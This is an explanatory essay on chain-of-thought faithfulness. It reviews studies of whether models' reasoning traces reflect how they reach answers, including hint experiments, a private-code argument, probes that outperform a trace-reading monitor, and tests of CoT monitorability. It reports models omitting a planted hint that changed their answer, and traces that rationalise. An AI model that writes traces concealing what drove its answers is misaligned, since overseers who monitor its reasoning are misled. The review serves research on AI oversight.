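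Some inferences depend on what the words mean. Suppose someone says that Maria is in Lyon or in France, and then that she is not in France. The logical form alone implies that she is in Lyon. Anyone who knows that Lyon is in France will see that this conclusion contradicts the second statement, and will question the statements instead of accepting the conclusion.

Valentino and colleagues tested steering on Rulebreakers, which measures whether a model can tell when formal inference leads to factually unacceptable conclusions. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 85.6% for Gemma 2 9B, fell slightly for Llama 3.2 1B, and did not change for Qwen 2.5 7B. On a separate test of multi-step deduction, the Llama and Qwen models improved by 3 or 4 points, but Gemma's score fell by 10. A developer could switch steering on only for questions about formal validity, but the system would need a reliable way to recognise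 them.

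## What a reader can infer from a reasoning trace

Most people who use a language model see only its answer and sometimes its reasoning trace, and they may treat the trace as a record of how the model reached the answer. Some researchers do too. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that use CoT treat it as a way to interpret the model.

A trace can be three different things:

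- useful computation, if writing the steps helps the model reach a correct answer
- a correct derivation, if the answer follows from what the problem supplied
- a true account, if the steps give the reasons that actually produced the answer

Written steps can help a model reach its answer, form a correct derivation, or explain why the model gave that answer, and each can occur without the other two. A model that has memorised the roses argument can still write a correct derivation that neither helped it nor explains its answer. If a prompt contains a note giving the answer as B, and the model writes that it is picking B because of the note, that may be a true explanation, but it isn't a derivation, and the model could have copied the B without writing any steps. Steps that help a model without being a derivation or an explanation are harder to imagine, but one experiment came close to producing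 them.

### Steps that help without proving anything

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) measures the usefulness and correctness of traces separately. It uses artificial word problems whose traces a program can check. In one, the solver must work out how many organs there are in a salt marsh from the number of manatees per marsh and the numbers of various organs per manatee. All the arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after dividing by 23 is kept.

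The researchers trained small models (124 million parameters) from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23. The models differed only in whether they learned from correct traces, traces whose opening sentences had been scrambled into a jumble of words and symbols, traces from unrelated problems, or answers alone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

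| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| From other problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

With 30% of the sentences scrambled, the model solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for the model that wrote no trace. None of its traces passed the check, so they helped even though they were not correct derivations. But a trace fails the check if any part is unreadable, and the remaining sentences were still in order, so the model may have done much of its work in steps a person could follow.

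The model with traces from other problems solved 82% of the problems in the training range while writing irrelevant steps, but those steps didn't help, since the model with no traces solved 88%. Many of these problems were short enough to solve without any steps. At 15 operations, the model with irrelevant traces got only 20% right, while answering zero every time would score about 15%.

Results on the short problems also suggest that a model can write a correct derivation without needing it to solve the problem. The model trained on correct traces wrote valid ones for every problem of up to four operations, but the model with no traces solved all of those problems too.

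Even the model trained on correct traces sometimes wrote invalid ones. At 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace, but at 23 operations 31.6% did. In about half of these invalid traces, a reader could find the fault only by comparing the trace with the problem. In the manatee problem, for example, each manatee has 21 salivary glands and each marsh has 21 manatees, so a step that adds the number of manatees instead of the number of glands still gets the right total. Most of the less obvious errors left the answer correct because of coincidences like this, or because a later step multiplied the wrong value by zero. An invalid trace is even more likely to reach the correct verdict on a syllogism by chance, because there are only two possible verdicts, compared with 23 possible answers here.

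A tidy trace isn't strong evidence of good reasoning either. Earlier researchers noticed that models trained on these problems calculated only the quantities they needed, and took this as a sign of planning. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity. On 15-operation problems, only 40% of its traces left out all the unnecessary quantities, compared with 99.9% of the original model's. The tidiness came largely from the training examples, so a model that starts a syllogism trace by identifying the logical form may also be copying a style.

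These are tiny models on one artificial task, and the researchers did not measure whether any trace accurately described the model's processing. Large models' traces may be much more reliable, but a correct answer and a fluent trace don't establish that.

### Text for the reader, memory for the model

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of how written steps can help a model even if they don't describe what it does. They compare the model to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard but whose memory resets every ten seconds. Between resets, the person can read the board and add one word. The words allow the work to continue, but they needn't describe all the thinking behind them and could be in a private code.

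For a language model, the trace serves as the board. Levy and colleagues therefore think of it as the state of a computation, meaning the information needed for the next step, rather than an explanation of the previous steps.

Their main example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number after the first comes from multiplying the earlier numbers in pairs, first with last and so on, and adding the results:

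42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1

A program that writes out the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 needs the first five numbers to calculate 42. Those numbers don't explain how it calculated 42, because the output doesn't show the multiplication and addition. The program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. It would then write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and still calculate the sequence correctly, but anyone who took the output literally would be misled.

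The first half of this argument is hard to dispute, because a trace leaves out most of the processing behind each word and so can't be a complete account. The second half shows only that a private code is possible. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that training on ordinary language may push models to use words in their ordinary sense, and there is some evidence that they do. The models that Wan and colleagues tested often followed each other's reasoning, which would be surprising if each model wrote in a code that no other model could read.

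### How often traces mention what influenced the answer

To test whether a trace accurately describes how a model reached its answer, researchers need to know at least one thing that influenced the answer. They usually introduce that influence themselves by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to an option the model didn't choose at first. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its trace mentions the hint.

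*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews the early results. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) found that a suggestion from a supposed expert, or a pattern in the position of the correct answers, could change models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace may still omit what changed the answer.

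Young then tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights on 498 questions. The models acknowledged the hints between 40% and 90% of the time, averaging 70%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, almost twice the figure from the earlier study. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a more generous definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

The rate also depended heavily on the scoring method. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the rate was 54% if a judge model judged whether each trace relied on the hint, and 97% if any trace containing certain phrases counted. These methods measure different things, because a trace can mention the professor and then give other reasons for the answer. Users may see fewer mentions of the hints, since key phrases about them appeared in about 87% of the traces but only 29% of the final answers.

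These percentages don't transfer directly to belief bias, because a hint is a separate sentence that a model can quote, whereas the plausibility of a conclusion comes from the model's own knowledge. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a closer case, in which models had to stay faithful to a source text. In 65% of its traces on one group of sources, Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation before departing from it. GPT-4o most often failed by departing from the source with no sign of this in the trace. A model with belief bias could likewise state in its trace that it rejects the whales argument because whales don't walk, or it could add a convenient fact without comment, as in the cows trace.

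### Leaving something out is not the same as making it up

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace which omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. They tested whether a hint can influence the answer through steps that never mention it, by mixing questions and traces from runs with and without the hint. Writing p for the probability of the hinted answer, they calculated two effects:

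direct effect = p(question with hint, original trace) − p(original question, original trace)

indirect effect = p(original question, trace written with hint) − p(original question, original trace)

The indirect effect measures how much the new trace changes the answer when the hint is absent. With a professor's hint, this effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so the steps did influence the answers.

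This doesn't rule out rationalisation. A trace written to defend the hinted option will push a model towards that option even if it doesn't mention the hint. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) argues more generally that a trace can be necessary for an answer and still omit information in the prompt that influenced it. Plausibility could also influence a trace without being mentioned, and may be why the model added a fact in the cows trace.

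Zaman and Srivastava also generated many traces per question. The chance that at least one trace mentioned the hint rose with the number of traces, reaching almost 90% after 16 for one model with the professor's hint. They take this as a sign of incompleteness. But the chance would rise this way even if single traces rarely mentioned the hint. If each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning it, 16 traces would include at least one mention 89% of the time, yet someone reading a single trace would usually find no mention of it.

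Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tested whether a monitor could tell from the trace if a hint had changed a model's answer or if the model would have given that answer anyway. They ran three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with and without hints and selected cases where the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. A probe on the activations at the end of the trace identified the changed answers better than GPT-5-nano, which read the whole trace and knew how the researchers had planted the hint. A probe applied before the first reasoning step did about as well as GPT-5-nano.

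The comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled examples and the monitor, GPT-5-nano, is a small model. Removing every trace that mentioned the hint also removed the cases easiest to catch by reading. The early probe may have detected only whether the hint matched the answer the model would have given without it. Still, the activations contained information about the cause of the answer that the monitor did not find in the text.

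### Problems too hard to answer at once

The blogger nostalgebraist thinks results like these have produced too much scepticism. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024) points out that many tests check only whether the answer depends entirely on the trace. Accurate post-hoc reasoning would fail such a test. Tests that insert false steps have a similar weakness. A model fails one of these if it correctly answers that Parisians speak French after researchers edit its trace to state that people in France speak Italian.

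The post's main positive argument starts from the same fact as Levy and colleagues' whiteboard analogy, which is that a model can do only a limited amount of sequential processing before it produces each token. If a problem needs more, the model has to pass intermediate results through the tokens it writes. Those tokens are usually ordinary language, so people can learn a lot by reading them.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, examined this argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). The researchers gave models maths problems that they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were trivial, while others required a calculation that the models could not do without written steps. In 21,272 runs with the difficult clues, the researchers found only three in which a model may have neither acknowledged the clue nor shown how it worked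 the clue out. Chen and colleagues' stricter standard requires the model to acknowledge the clue, and models often did not do so even when the clue was difficult.

Newer models show a similar pattern. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on science questions. With simple hints, every model gave the hinted answer, without acknowledging the hint, more often than it gave that answer with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for the least affected models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With hints that required a calculation, the difference was at most 5 points. When models followed these harder hints, they worked them out openly. Dhoot and Hao note that some models may have ignored the harder hints because they could not decode them, so the result does not show that the models are inclined to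 be open.

Short syllogisms are closer to the simple hints. Almost all of Dhoot and Hao's models could solve small deductive puzzles without written steps, although OLMo3-32B and gpt-oss-120b needed them. Bertolazzi and colleagues' ten models also judged most syllogisms correctly without steps. A reader can therefore infer little about most of their correct verdicts from the argument from necessity. The argument is stronger for an item that a model reliably gets wrong without steps and right with them, because the steps must have contributed something.

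The argument is weakest for the errors that matter most here, because a model can recognise that birds aren't cows, and so reach a believable wrong verdict, without any written steps. Such a verdict may also be harder to detect than the use of a clue in METR's experiment, since a bad argument about cows can be as short and smooth as a good one. METR's automatic detector caught 99% of clue use, even when the clues were trivial, but the maths problems were so difficult that a trace without a real solution stood out.

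OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better base models can do more reasoning without written steps, so more problems may come to resemble short syllogisms in this respect. But models don't always stop writing steps they no longer need. When Dhoot and Hao's models followed the harder types of hint, they mentioned the hint more than 70% of the time, even where they could have decoded it without writing any steps.

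### How to test a trace

A reader can check a proof or counter-model in a trace against the premises. If it is correct, it settles whether the argument is valid, even if the model wrote it as a rationalisation. But one good trace is weak evidence that the model will judge the next argument correctly, because the model may have reached its verdict in some way the trace doesn't show.

A reader can learn more by comparing the model's verdicts on arguments with the same form but different content than by reading the trace alone. The roses argument, the mice argument and a version with invented words are all invalid. If the model accepts only the roses argument, plausibility is the likely reason. If it accepts all three, it has probably misunderstood the form. Including a valid form as well helps identify a model that rejects everything, which would otherwise look unbiased. Putting each argument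 in a new conversation prevents earlier verdicts from influencing later ones.

Different verdicts on one pair of arguments with the same form aren't enough to show a content effect. If a model makes random mistakes on 10% of arguments whatever their content, its verdicts on such a pair will differ 18% of the time. The reader needs to try several sets of nouns to see whether the mistakes depend on how plausible the conclusion is.

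A similar comparison can test the reason a trace gives. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes changing whatever the trace presents as decisive and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the trace implies. Suppose a model rejects the whales argument because whales don't walk. Replacing "walk" with "breathe" makes every statement true and keeps the argument's form the same. If the model now accepts the argument, the trace probably gave a real reason for the first verdict, though a bad one. If the model still rejects it, something else was influencing its verdict. Even a reason that passes this test may not be the only one, since *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports traces that left out important parts of a model's decision.
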